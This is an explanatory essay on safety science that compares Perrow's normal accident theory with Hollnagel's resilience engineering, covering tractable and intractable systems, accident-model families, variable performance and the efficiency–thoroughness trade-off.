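# Resilience engineering's revision of normal accident theory: intractable systems and variable performance

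## What did Perrow's chart say, and what did resilience engineering object to?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory, an explanation of major accidents in hazardous technology, in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The book grew out of his analysis of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that some systems, because of the way their parts connect, will have accidents that no amount of care can fully prevent. Resilience engineering is a school of safety research that took shape about twenty years later. Erik Hollnagel, one of its founders, kept half of Perrow's theory but replaced the question of how complex a system is with the question of how well anyone can describe it. In his view, many accidents start without a broken part or a blunder, when ordinary differences in how people do their work happen to combine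 badly.

### The two axes

Perrow sorted systems by two properties, which he drew as the axes of a chart. He used "system" broadly. A nuclear plant in his sense includes its operators, procedures and supplies as well as its pipes and pumps, and the chart also includes universities and post offices.

One axis runs from linear to complex interactions. The number of parts matters less here than how they affect one another. An assembly line can have many parts, but a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end, and the workers can see what has gone wrong. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see.

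In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, Perrow listed the marks of such a system. Its parts sit close together. It has common-mode connections, where one component serves several others, so all of them lose it at once if it fails. It has feedback loops, through which the results of a process affect the process. Operators depend on indirect information, such as a gauge or warning light, to infer what is happening inside a vessel they cannot open. Several controls interact, substitutes are hard to find, and people only partly understand the process. Engineers often accept all this for efficiency. In a chemical plant, for instance, they use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in the first stage can spread to the second.

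The other axis is coupling, or how far one part of a system depends on another without slack. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed, their sequence is fixed, and only one method reaches the goal. There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff, and any buffers or spare parts are ones that designers planned beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise by delaying a step, changing the order of the work or finding a substitute that nobody had planned for.

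A system can score high on one axis and low on the other. A dam is tightly coupled, since a failure in one part brings down others before anyone can isolate it, but its interactions are linear and an engineer can understand what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments, committees and courses interact in unexpected ways (Perrow remarked that universities value this), yet another teacher can stand in for an absent one, and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

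| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, post offices | Universities, research and development firms |

A system's position on the chart can also change. Perrow says air traffic control became more loosely coupled once controllers could use separation rules and narrow routes to keep aircraft apart. The jet engine has simpler interactions than the piston engine that came before it.

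### From the chart to unavoidable accidents

Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Designs have flaws, equipment breaks, procedures have gaps and operators make mistakes. Engineers know this, so they add alarms, buffers and backup equipment, which deal with most single failures. But in a system with complex interactions, two or more failures, each perhaps small, can combine in a way that no designer foresaw and no training covered, defeating the safeguards and confusing the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it.

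Perrow concluded that accidents are built into a system only when it has both complex interactions and tight coupling. If coupling is loose, operators who don't understand a failure have time to think and other ways to carry on. If interactions are linear, operators may be unable to stop a failure, but they can understand it, and engineers can prevent the next one. Perrow called the built-in accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, though he thought they were rare.

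Perrow's model case was Three Mile Island, where he counted four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of the four on its own. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made things worse by responding as they had been trained to. More than half of the reactor core melted. According to Perrow, the rest was saved by someone who arrived about two hours into the accident and looked at the problem afresh.

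Perrow doubted that adding safeguards would solve the problem, since each safety device is also another part that can interact with the others. If a system in the tightly coupled, complex corner of his chart could kill hundreds of people at once, he recommended that societies abandon it, cut it back sharply, or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

Perrow's theory covers only system accidents, in which several failures interact. He distinguished these from component failure accidents, which are far more common and which people could have prevented. He did not count the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal gas release, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because in each of them designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes.

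Perrow placed systems on the chart by judgment rather than measurement, and he admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some of them partly by how often they had accidents. If he did, the chart would explain accidents with a classification that already took them into account. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, quoted the footnote and added that he gave whole industries a single position although designs within an industry differ. It also noted that accident rates do not follow the chart. Commercial aircraft sit in the dangerous corner and have a very good record, while mining sits lower down and has a very bad one. This last objection is weaker than it seems, because Perrow never claimed that system accidents were common and did not count most mining accidents among them. But it does mean that the chart should not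 be read as a ranking of industries by danger.

### The founding of resilience engineering

Towards the end of his encyclopedia entry, Perrow wrote that he and his colleagues had studied how systems fail but had "yet to look at the other side of systems: their resiliency". By resiliency he meant the alternative paths that operators discover and that engineers never planned.

In October 2004, a group of safety researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, to take up a closely related question. Sweden's civil aviation and nuclear authorities sponsored the symposium. In *Resilience Engineering*, a review of the resulting book, Evans (2006) counted 21 papers, mostly by academics from the United States and Europe. According to *Safety-II in Practice*, a later book from the same school, the first noted use of the field's name, "resilience engineering", was in a presentation that the researcher David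 Woods made for NASA in 2000, after a series of accidents in space exploration.

Hollnagel, Woods and Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published that book, also called *Resilience Engineering*, in 2006. Its central idea is that people and organisations must constantly adjust what they do to the conditions they meet, and that these adjustments are never exact because time and resources are limited. On this view, failure comes from the same adjustments that usually bring success, and it can happen without anything breaking down.

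This leads to the field's best-known claim, that safety is something a system does rather than something it has. Hollnagel (2008), in *From protection to resilience*, contrasted this claim with the definition used by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, which treats safety as a state in which the risk of harm stays at or below an acceptable level. Managers who work with that definition naturally measure safety by counting bad events and hoping that the count falls. As the organisation becomes safer, this measure gives them less data, and a perfect record would give them none.

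Hollnagel wanted managers to look instead at what people do. A plant has relief valves and a manual whether or not anyone is paying attention, but people have to keep noticing when conditions have drifted from those in the manual and change the work in time. He named four abilities an organisation needs for this: responding to what happens, monitoring what could soon become critical, anticipating what may come later, and learning from what has happened.

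Patriarca (2021), in *Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management*, calls all this a paradigm shift in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense of a change in the basic picture that a science works from. Part of the shift was already twenty years old by then, because Perrow had moved the explanation of accidents from the careless operator towards the whole system. The newer part was the interest in normal work, including the great majority of days, when nothing goes wrong.

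### Three families of accident model

Investigators begin with some idea of how accidents happen, and that idea guides their search. Patriarca cites a slogan from the field: what you look for is what you find. Hollnagel therefore paid close attention to these general ideas, called accident models, and divided them into three families in *Barriers and Accident Prevention*.

In sequential models, an accident is the last event in a chain. The classic example is the domino model, which the American safety writer Herbert Heinrich published in 1931. In it, each event triggers the next in a fixed order until someone gets hurt. Investigators trace the chain back to its first event, the root cause, and try to remove it.

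Epidemiological models are named for their comparison of accidents to disease, in which an infection can lie dormant until something triggers it. In the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, the slices are an organisation's defences, the holes are weaknesses in them, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some weaknesses are active failures, such as an operator's unsafe act, and others are latent conditions that managers or designers created long before the accident. On this view, organisations prevent accidents by strengthening their defences.

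In systemic models, an accident results from the behavior of the whole system, and the investigator may find no single chain of events to trace back. Baxter's *Resilience Engineering*, a short handbook chapter, classes two methods as systemic. In Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), analysts describe an activity as a set of coupled functions and trace how their ordinary variations combine. Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem.

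The choice of model changes how one explains the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which killed all 88 people on board in January 2000. Investigators found a broken part, the jackscrew and nut that held the aircraft's horizontal stabilizer. Someone with a sequential model could start the chain there. Someone with an epidemiological model would go on to the missing redundancy and the gaps in regulation, which Patriarca also lists. Someone with a systemic model would ask how a whole set of practices and decisions had come to seem normal over the years to the people involved.

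Hollnagel thought investigators had been slow to move along this line. A study he co-wrote, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (2008), put the typical lag of investigation methods behind changes in technology and organisations at 20 years or more. He argued elsewhere that most established methods for assessing safety dated from roughly 1965 to 1985 and suited the systems of that time.

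### Two objections to the older models

In *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)*, Hollnagel (2008) listed six assumptions that the older methods share. His argument depends mostly on two of them, which he discussed again in 2015 with two health-care researchers, Robert Wears and Jeffrey Braithwaite.

One assumption is that analysts can take a system apart into meaningful pieces and so describe it completely. A fault tree, for example, is a diagram that starts from an accident and branches downwards into the combinations of failures that could produce it. To draw one, an analyst needs a list of the parts and the connections between them, and the system must not change during the analysis. If the list omits a connection, the tree will too, but the probability calculated for the accident will look just as precise. Hollnagel, Wears and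 Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, argued that nobody can take an intensive care unit apart in this way, and they described the numbers produced by such attempts as having "illusory precision". Hollnagel calls systems that cannot be fully described "intractable".

The second assumption is that each part either works or fails, a view Hollnagel and his co-authors called "bimodal". It suits a valve, which opens or sticks, and engineers can find out how often valves stick by testing enough of them. But a handover between two nurses may be shorter than usual, or late, or leave out a detail that on most days would not matter, and still do its job. An analyst who has to mark it as a success or a failure will usually wait to see how the patient fared, so the mark cannot explain the outcome. Hollnagel and colleagues concluded that the distinction has no meaning for people and organisations,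 because the same everyday adjustments lie behind good and bad outcomes.

They accepted the bimodal view for technical components and agreed that analysts can still treat many adverse events in the old way. Leveson, Hollnagel's co-editor in 2006, came to think that they had described the older practice unfairly. In *Safety III* (2020), she wrote that Hollnagel's picture of what safety engineers do bears little or no resemblance to their actual work.

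The objection to treating parts as bimodal, either working or failed, challenges Perrow more than the objection about intractable systems. He had already listed limited understanding as a feature of complex systems, so he would probably have accepted that some systems can't be fully described. But although Perrow's accidents happen without anyone doing anything seriously wrong, they still begin with failures, such as the four at Three Mile Island, whereas Hollnagel's can begin without any.

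## What makes a system tractable or intractable?

Hollnagel's case against the older methods depends on being able to tell which systems people can describe completely and which they cannot. Hollnagel gave a test for this in his 2008 paper *From protection to resilience*. A system is tractable, he wrote, only if it meets four conditions:

1. People know the principles by which it works.
2. A description of it does not need too many details.
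3. Someone can produce the description fairly quickly.
4. The system does not change in the meantime.

The further a system falls short of these, the more intractable it is. In his book *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel gave an assembly line and a suburban railway as examples of tractable systems, and financial markets and emergency management after a natural disaster as examples of intractable ones. (*On the difference between tractable and intractable systems* (mamund, 2014), a reader's online post, quotes the passage.) An engineer who spends a month writing down how a suburban railway runs will probably find it running the same way at the end. After an earthquake, the open roads, the supplies and the people in charge can change by the hour, so a coordinator's chart of who is doing what may be outdated by the time it is finished.

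The most important condition, according to Hollnagel, is that the system must not change. He called this condition "in a way" a synthesis of the other three. He did not explain why, but his reasoning can be reconstructed. People who only partly know how a system works need time to find out, and recording many details also takes time. The longer the work takes, the more likely the system is to change before the description is finished. If the system never changed, the delay would not matter. A large pipe organ has thousands of parts, but an organ builder who takes two years to document one will still have an accurate document.

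An intractable system is also "underspecified", meaning that nobody can write instructions to cover all the conditions in which people must work. Hollnagel applied this term only to the human and organisational parts of a system. In another passage that mamund (2014) copied, he wrote that an engine runs only if someone has specified every component and how the components fit together. On this view, a hospital can be intractable even if its infusion pumps are completely specified.

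Machines can also be intractable. Leveson pointed out in her 2020 paper that modern engineered systems have too many possible states for anyone to test them all, so designers can no longer assume that they will find every design error before use. Programmers can specify software line by line and still not know everything it will do. This is even more true of a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules.

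### The redrawn chart

In the slides for his 2008 talk on the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, Hollnagel used the idea to redraw Perrow's chart. He kept coupling as the vertical axis but changed the horizontal axis from linear and complex interactions to "manageability", which ran from high (tractable) to low (intractable). He added financial markets, air traffic control and public services, and left out nuclear weapons accidents, aircraft and trade schools, among others.

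Many systems fall in about the same place on the two horizontal axes. An assembly line has linear interactions and is tractable, while a nuclear plant has complex interactions and is more or less intractable. But placing a system on each axis requires different evidence. An analyst would place a chemical plant on Perrow's chart by looking at its pipes, shared components and feedback loops, and on Hollnagel's by asking how long it takes to describe the plant and whether the last description is still correct.

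Perrow's and Hollnagel's charts can therefore rank the same systems differently. A chemical plant may have complex interactions that its engineers have documented thoroughly and hardly altered in twenty years. A warehouse may have simple interactions but new contractors, shifts and suppliers every month. The chemical plant would be the more worrying of the two on Perrow's chart, while the warehouse might be harder to manage on Hollnagel's.

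### Choosing a method to fit the system

Hollnagel and Josephine Speziali give the fullest account of the new axis in the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's study of investigation methods, which they wrote for the country's nuclear inspectorate. They wanted to help investigators choose a method that could handle the system in which an accident had happened, and they started from Perrow's chart.

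They said they changed the horizontal axis "for practical reasons", which understates the change. They explained that "complexity" can refer to how complicated a system is in itself or to how much someone needs to know to define it. They thought the first sense had no scientific meaning, because nobody can refer to a system's complexity independently of how they view or describe it. They measured the second by the number of parameters needed to define a system fully in space and time. So they asked how easy the system is to describe, and judged that by the level of detail, whether anyone has a worked-out model of the system, and how fast the system changes.

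This argument is about what scientists can sensibly measure. Hollnagel and Speziali offered no evidence that tractability predicts accidents better than Perrow's dimension of interactions does.

Their examples show that the same site can be easy to describe at some times and hard at others. A home furnace and the normal functions of a post office are tractable. A hospital emergency department is intractable, and so is an outage at a nuclear plant, when the reactor is shut down and the normal routine no longer applies. In both intractable cases, they wrote, the activities are not standardised and change too fast to describe completely.

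They then sorted the investigation methods by the kind of system each could handle:

| | Tractable systems | Intractable systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose coupling** | Accident Evolution and Barrier Analysis, HERA, root cause analysis, HINT | None |
| **Tight coupling** | Swiss cheese model, MTO, CREAM | STAMP, FRAM |

The methods for loosely coupled, tractable systems each look for a particular kind of fault. Accident Evolution and Barrier Analysis looks for failed safeguards, HERA for human errors in air traffic control, and HINT for trends in minor human errors. MTO, from the Swedish words for human, technology and organisation, gives equal weight to all three and was already widely used at Swedish nuclear plants. CREAM, an earlier method of Hollnagel's, looks for working conditions in which people lose control of what they are doing.

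The study's summary puts the number of selected methods at seven, but the groups in the table add up to nine. According to the main text, Hollnagel and Speziali started with 21 methods and dropped 11 that either overlapped with others or were not primarily investigation methods. Of the remaining ten, they mentioned general barrier analysis only as a relative of Accident Evolution and Barrier Analysis and gave it no separate entry, leaving nine. Their conclusions also refer to nine methods, so "seven" is probably a slip.

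No method appears for loosely coupled, intractable systems. They said nobody had needed to invent one, because these are mostly social systems, such as universities and research companies, which have had few notable accidents.

They matched root cause analysis to tractable, loosely coupled systems for two reasons. An investigator can trace causes backwards only with a good enough description of the system to follow the chain. And in a tightly coupled system, removing the root cause gives little assurance that the accident won't happen again by another route. In their view, FRAM works better with an incomplete description because its users look at functions, which may come and go with the demands of the situation, and don't need a fixed list of parts.

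They placed the methods by reasoning about the assumptions behind them, not by testing them on the same set of accidents. They noted that investigators very rarely examine one accident in more than one way, so there was no easy way to check whose findings were right. Hollnagel had also devised two of the nine methods, including one of the two in the most demanding corner. But they said explicitly that FRAM was not better than root cause analysis, only suited to different problems.

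### A plant and its parts

According to Hollnagel and Speziali, a nuclear plant as a whole is tightly coupled and more or less intractable, but a method for tractable systems may be enough when an accident involves only a subsystem or a single component. The inspectorate agreed in its foreword. It thought that most incidents the nuclear industry investigates are more tractable and less tightly coupled, and that even MTO could be too powerful and time-consuming for the simplest ones.

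To help investigators decide, Hollnagel and Speziali suggested six questions. Three concern tractability:

- Had something similar happened before?
- Did the organisation have procedures ready for responding?
- Did people bring the situation under control quickly?

The others concern coupling:

- Did the accident stay within one clearly defined subsystem?
- Were the consequences of a familiar kind?
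- Were they in proportion to the event that started the accident?

Answering "yes" to the questions about tractability suggests that the system is tractable, and answering "yes" to the questions about coupling suggests that it is loosely coupled. Suppose a feedwater pump stops, a failure that has happened before, and the operators follow the written procedure and start the spare within minutes. All six answers are "yes", so the investigator can use a simple method, even though the pump is in a nuclear plant.

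The questions are practical, but they do not test the four conditions. They are about an accident that has already happened, so they cannot help a safety manager predict whether a new plant will be tractable. The question about familiar consequences also seems to be as much about what people understand as about coupling. And the answers depend on what investigators believe at the start, when they know least. Hollnagel and Speziali acknowledged this, but trusted experienced investigators to avoid bias.

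### When a description takes longer than the system allows

Hollnagel gave no formula for how description time and change work against each other, but a small calculation can show it. The calculation is not his, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose a team needs 12 weeks to describe how a hospital department works. Changes, such as a new rota or drug cabinet, arrive at random and independently, once every 4 weeks on average. The chance that no change arrives during the work is e^(−T/m), where T is the time the description takes and m is the average time between changes. Here T/m is 12/4, or 3, so the chance that the description is still true when the team finishes is e^−3, or about 5%. In a department that averages one change a year, T/m is 12/52, and the chance is about 79%.

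The chance depends only on the ratio of the two times. If the team in the fast-changing department could finish in 2 weeks instead of 12, its chance would rise from 5% to 61%. To reach 90%, it would have to finish in about three days.

The calculation is strict because it assumes that any change ruins the description. If only one change in ten mattered for the team's purpose, the chance in the fast-changing department would be 74%, even with 12 weeks of work. The team could also keep correcting its description as the department changed. If it added each change within a week, the description would be fully up to date about 78% of the time (e^(−1/4)).

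But corrections are quick only if a change in one part of the system leaves the rest of the description accurate. In a department with complex interactions, a new drug cabinet may alter when nurses hand over, how often the pharmacist visits and which patients wait, and the team may have to recheck most of its description. So Perrow's question of how the parts connect still matters on Hollnagel's axis, because the connections help determine how long a system takes to describe and how much of the description a single change makes inaccurate.

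### The system or the observer?

The team that cuts its work from 12 weeks to 2 has made the department more tractable without changing anything in it. Better drawings could also make a chemical plant more tractable, and the plant could become less tractable if the only engineer who understood the control room retired. A plant can therefore move on Hollnagel's chart because someone has learned or forgotten something about it, whereas it usually moves on Perrow's because someone has redesigned it or changed how it operates.

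Tractability can depend on an observer and still be a scientific idea. Engineers already use properties of this kind. In control theory, a system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs, and controllable if someone can steer it through its inputs. Adding a sensor can make a process observable without changing the process. Flach, Carroll and colleagues (2015), in *Striving for safety*, applied these two ideas to organisations, relating observability to how people and groups combine information to judge the state of things, and controllability to how they act to meet safety goals.

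Perrow's list of the features of complexity already included indirect information and limited understanding, which concern the operators as much as the plant. Leveson rejected much of Hollnagel's vocabulary as undefined or non-standard, but she also held that a system is a model in someone's mind. She wrote that a traveller and a shopkeeper at the same airport may see systems with different purposes and parts.

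Still, whether a system is tractable depends on who the observer is. Hollnagel cited unstable fighter aircraft as an example of systems that "we are unable to control". Leveson replied that people do control them, using computers, and that without the computers the aircraft would crash on every flight. A pilot alone cannot control such an aircraft, but a pilot with a flight computer can, so calling it uncontrollable is incomplete without specifying by whom.

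*Essays on socio-technical vulnerabilities and strategies of control in Integrated Operations* (Albrechtsen, Andersen and colleagues, 2010) contains conflicting views on whether intractability is just a lack of knowledge. The essays cover the Norwegian oil industry, where companies had begun to use live data to run offshore work jointly with people elsewhere. In his essay, Hollnagel argued that nobody can manage a system effectively or assess its risks without a clear description of it.

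Jørn Vatn, a safety researcher in Trondheim, thought this went too far. He took the example of maintenance on a pressurised vessel, where a crew has to reset a series of valves according to a plan, and a valve in the wrong position can release gas. The plan relies on drawings that many people update, and nobody can list in advance every way an outdated drawing might get into it. But an analyst can count how often past plans were wrong. In Vatn's illustration, the historical rate is 5%. The analyst lowers the estimate to 4% because the company keeps its documents well, then raises it to 8% because crews will soon be doing more maintenance at short notice, with less time to check. Vatn treats a probability as an expression of the analyst's uncertainty, so he thinks an intractable system only requires a more cautious number.

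Vatn's example is a good reply to the claim that nobody can assess the risks of an intractable system. But it works because someone can count past plans and future plans will probably resemble them. The step from 4% to 8% is a judgment. Vatn also said one example could not show that the approach would work everywhere.

Leveson wrote in 2026 that air transport is constantly changing, but that engineers have greatly reduced its accidents by designing the whole system, including its organisations, to control hazards. To prevent collisions, a designer has to know how to keep aircraft apart, but doesn't need a complete account of what pilots and controllers do. Aviation's record doesn't show which of its many improvements reduced accidents, but it does show that designing for safety can prevent many accidents in a system that keeps changing.

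Tor Olav Grøtan, another contributor to the 2010 collection, disagreed with Vatn and denied that more analysis can always reduce complexity to uncertainty. He drew on the Cynefin framework, which sorts situations by how well people can understand cause and effect in them. Further study would reveal the causes in a "knowable" situation, but events in a "complex" one make sense only afterwards, partly because the people involved interpret what is going on and adapt to it.

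Under Hollnagel's conditions, a plant counts as intractable if its description is unfinished, either because nobody has studied the plant or because it keeps changing. More study will help in the first case, but in the second the money may be better spent on watching what happens and preparing to respond.

One of Hollnagel's examples shows how hard it can be to tell intractability from ordinary ignorance. In November 1960, an American Redstone rocket carrying an unmanned Mercury capsule rose a few inches from its launch pad before its engine cut out and it settled back down. A plug in its tail had come out before the control cables did, which created an unintended electrical path. Hollnagel called this an early sign of intractability. Engineers could explain the whole event afterwards, which suggests ordinary ignorance, but the hardware had also been changing. Hollnagel (2008) added in *From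 regular threats to unexampled events* that technicians rebuilt the plug after every launch by cutting back the burnt wire, until the cable was too short.

The confusion does most harm when Hollnagel moves from describing systems to explaining accidents. Hollnagel wrote that most adverse events in tractable systems come from something breaking or malfunctioning, and that most in intractable systems do not. But suppose two plants are identical except that one has lost its drawings. The missing drawings make that plant harder to describe, but they don't change why a pump seizes there. An accident caused by the seized pump would still come from a broken part rather than a combination of normal variations.

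Hollnagel's claim makes better sense if the incomplete description is the one that people in the plant work from. When managers cannot describe the work, they write procedures with gaps that workers have to fill with their own judgment, and this changes how accidents happen. An outside investigator's incomplete description has no such effect, but the four conditions leave open whose description counts.

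### Can anyone measure tractability?

Hollnagel did not say how many details make a system intractable, or how quickly someone must be able to describe a system for it to count as tractable. The detail needed also depends on the purpose of the description, since a passenger needs to know far less about a railway than a signalling engineer does.

In *From regular threats to unexampled events*, Hollnagel compared two systems on ten features and rated the tractability of one "High" and the other "Low", without giving a scale. He rated the structural and functional stability of the less tractable system as "Good". That is odd if the most important condition for tractability is that a system should not change, unless he meant something else by stability.

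Hollnagel also changed the criteria in the essay that Albrechtsen and colleagues published in 2010. He no longer listed the speed of description separately, and he added independence from other systems. The addition makes sense because many complexities arise at the boundaries between systems, as Engineering X's *Navigating uncertainty in complex systems* also notes. But dependence on other systems sounds very much like coupling, which already has its own axis. If the same fact about a plant moves it along both axes, the chart no longer measures two separate things.

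The category of intractable systems may also be too wide. In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel counted practically all systems that combine people and technology as intractable, whether complex or simple, according to a passage that mamund (2014) copied. Yet assembly lines and post offices, his standard examples of tractable systems, employ people too. The two views are hard to reconcile unless tractability is a matter of degree, in which case the chart needs a way to show how tractable a system is.

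Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, reported frequent criticism that the main schools of safety research do not define their core concepts precisely. Leveson and colleagues had also complained that the concepts in normal accident theory were ambiguous, so when Hollnagel gave up Perrow's axis, he replaced one imprecise measure with another.

Parts of tractability look measurable. Two teams could describe the same hospital ward separately, record how long they took and compare their accounts. A month later, they could check how many of their statements were still true. Knowledge of the principles by which the ward works would be harder to score, but the teams could ask staff to predict the effects of a planned change, such as a new admissions rule, and check how many of the predictions were right.

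## Why must performance vary, and what is the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off?

Hollnagel cared about intractable systems mainly because of what people have to do to keep them running. In his 2008 paper on protection and resilience, he argued that the instructions for an intractable system never cover every situation, because the system changes before anyone can finish describing it. In his account, people at every level therefore have to vary what they do when they apply their instructions to conditions the writers did not have in mind. With limited time and resources, they settle for a change that is roughly right, which resilience engineers call an approximate adjustment.

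Suppose a ward's instructions require a nurse to check a patient every ten minutes during an infusion, and a patient in the next room falls halfway through it. The instructions do not cover what to do when both patients need her at once. She checks the infusion early, helps the other patient and comes back after fourteen minutes. She had no time to work out whether a fourteen-minute gap was safe, though it usually is.

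*Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* reports gaps of this kind at a single veterinary hospital, where staff give animals drugs by infusion. The written procedures did not cover the full range of conditions that staff met, and in some clinical areas following them was impractical.

Writing more instructions doesn't necessarily help. In *The ETTO Principle*, a slide presentation that shares its title with his 2009 book, Hollnagel (2013) cited a count of about 75 guidelines and policies that apply to emergency surgery on a broken hip. A surgical team cannot consult them all while the patient waits, so its members have to judge for themselves which ones matter.

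Machines increase the need for adjustment because they work well on their own only in stable, fully specified surroundings, which hospitals and airports don't provide. In a passage that mamund copied from the book, Hollnagel described people as a buffer between the technology and its surroundings, absorbing variation when there is too much and supplying it when there is too little. A laboratory technician acts as a buffer when she retypes a smudged label so that the analyser will accept the sample.

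### Theory W and Theory Z

Hollnagel contrasted two idealised explanations of why systems that combine people and technology are safe, and he called them Theory W and Theory Z. His four statements of each pair up roughly like this:

| | Theory W | Theory Z |
|---|---|---|
| **Equipment** | Designers design it well and staff maintain it scrupulously | People learn to overcome its flaws and glitches |
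| **Procedures** | They are complete and correct | People interpret them to suit the conditions |
| **Operators** | They behave as their training and managers prescribe | They adjust what they do to the demands of the situation |
| **Surprises** | Designers foresee them all and prepare a response | People notice when something goes wrong and can often correct it |

Under Theory W, any variation in how people work is a threat because it could lead to failure. Managers should therefore constrain it with barriers, interlocks, rules and standard procedures, or replace people with automation. Under Theory Z, the same variation produces both successes and failures, so removing it would remove the successes too. Managers should instead look for situations in which normal variations could combine badly, monitor the system, reduce variation when it risks getting out of control, and encourage it when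 it helps.

Hollnagel thought that Theory W was reasonable for tractable systems. But few people have ever believed its last statement, and in the same paper he quoted three safety researchers, Hale, Kirwan and Kjellén, who wrote that designers cannot prevent every accident. Theory W describes the assumptions behind certain methods better than it describes anyone's beliefs. Leveson's complaint that Hollnagel misdescribed safety engineers also applies here.

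Hollnagel later used the names Safety-I and Safety-II for a similar contrast. A white paper on NHS England's website (2015) concluded from Safety-II that investigators should first find out how an activity usually goes right and use that to explain why it occasionally goes wrong.

### Five sources of variation

According to Hollnagel, human performance would vary even without gaps in the instructions. He gave five reasons:

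- Muscles, senses and attention tire, and people need rest.
- People like to vary what they do, to avoid boredom or find an easier way.
- Colleagues have expectations about how much effort is acceptable, and an organisation's culture also affects how its members work.
- The demands and resources of the workplace change.
- Heat, humidity, noise and other physical conditions affect people.

He concluded that variation is inevitable, and added that this is no disadvantage because large systems need variation to make up for incomplete instructions. The five reasons support the first claim much better than the second. Ingenuity and responding to changing demands clearly help people adapt, but fatigue and noise mostly don't. A nurse who reacts slowly at the end of a night shift, for example, isn't filling a gap in her instructions. So the argument shows that people must be free to vary some of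 what they do, but not that all their actual variation is useful.

### What people trade

Hollnagel calls the most common kind of adjustment the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off, or ETTO. He had described it on his website by January 2006, when Vinson quoted from the page in *Failures and ETTO* (2006), and he published a book about it three years later.

In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), Hollnagel wrote that people and organisations frequently or always have to divide their time and effort between preparing an activity and doing it. They may favour thoroughness if they care most about safety and quality, and efficiency if they care most about output. It is "never possible to maximise efficiency and thoroughness at the same time", and an activity needs a minimum of each to succeed. A surgeon has to stop checking at some point in order to operate, but skipping the checks altogether risks operating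 on the wrong knee. Hollnagel added that machines make this trade-off only if people have designed or programmed them to.

Hounsgaard, a Danish specialist in health-care quality who has worked with Hollnagel since 2011, gives more detailed definitions in *Understanding and using the ETTO principle* (2018). She considers people thorough if they start an activity only when they are confident that the conditions are right for it to succeed without unwanted effects. She considers them efficient if they use only as much time, money, materials, staff, or mental and physical effort as they need to get an acceptable result.

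The claim that nobody can maximise both efficiency and thoroughness holds when resources are fixed. In a ten-minute consultation, a doctor who spends six minutes reading the patient's record has four left for the patient. But if someone reorganises the record so that it takes two minutes to read, she can be quicker and miss less. Hollnagel's principle does not rule out such improvements, though people may soon use up the time they save, for instance by booking more patients.

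Hollnagel argues that people often lean towards efficiency because their work is uncertain, not because they are lazy. In underspecified work, people don't know how long a task will take or when something will interrupt it, so it makes sense to finish early when they can. The spare time is a reserve for surprises and gives them a chance to think about how to do the work better. They may also earn praise or money for being quick, at least until a missed check causes trouble.

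Hollnagel used radio messages to aircraft approaching Frankfurt to show how much small time savings can matter. One instruction took a controller about 4.7 seconds in the standard wording and about 3.0 seconds in a shorter, non-standard version that left out words such as "cleared" and "approved". At busy times, more than 50 aircraft land in an hour and each needs about 14 transmissions, or some 700 in all. Saving one second on each transmission would free more than 11 minutes of radio time an hour. The omitted words help prevent misunderstandings, but the time saved by dropping them can be used to correct misunderstandings that occur.

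An older case shows how such a shortcut becomes a habit. In 1931, Heinrich, who devised the domino model, described a worker who lost his thumb to a circular saw. The worker had a push stick for moving boards past the blade, but he used his fingers. He had done this about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times in all, without being hurt. Using the stick would have added three steps to every cut: picking it up, placing it and putting it away. Each cut without an injury gave him a little more reason to think he did not need the extra steps.

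Strictly, using a push stick is part of making the cut, not preparing for it, so the case fits Hounsgaard's definitions better than the book's wording. Hollnagel used "thoroughness" for almost anything people do to make a bad result less likely, including checks during and after the work.

### Two similar ideas

Psychologists study a narrower effect, the speed–accuracy trade-off. In a typical experiment, someone watches moving dots and presses a button to report their direction. When the experimenter asks for faster answers, the person makes more mistakes, and the experimenter can plot accuracy against response time. The task stays the same. In Hollnagel's trade-off, people often change the task by skipping a step or leaving it to someone else, and they may save money or staff as well as time. An organisation can make this trade-off in its budget without anyone working faster.

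In the dot experiment, faster answers bring more errors, which the experimenter can count straight away, whereas the saw worker's shortcut did no visible harm for three months. Extra thoroughness can also cause a failure. Hollnagel divided the available time into "time to think", for recognising a situation and planning, and "time to do", for carrying out the plan. Someone who spends too long thinking may have a perfect plan and no time left to use it.

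Hollnagel also distinguished his idea from satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The book attributes satisficing to the limits of the human mind. Hollnagel preferred the word "sacrificing" because he thought people give up thoroughness mainly because of their surroundings. Systems have grown larger, changes come faster and spread further, and employers demand more. The difference matters to managers because training or a better memory would help with the limits of the mind but would do little about a workload that leaves no time to check.

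### Everyday rules

People rarely think of themselves as trading thoroughness for efficiency. They follow rules of thumb, and Hounsgaard listed 17 of Hollnagel's. They include:

- "It looks fine"
- "It is normally OK, there is no need to check"
- "It has been checked earlier by someone else"
- "It will be checked later by someone else"
- "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y"
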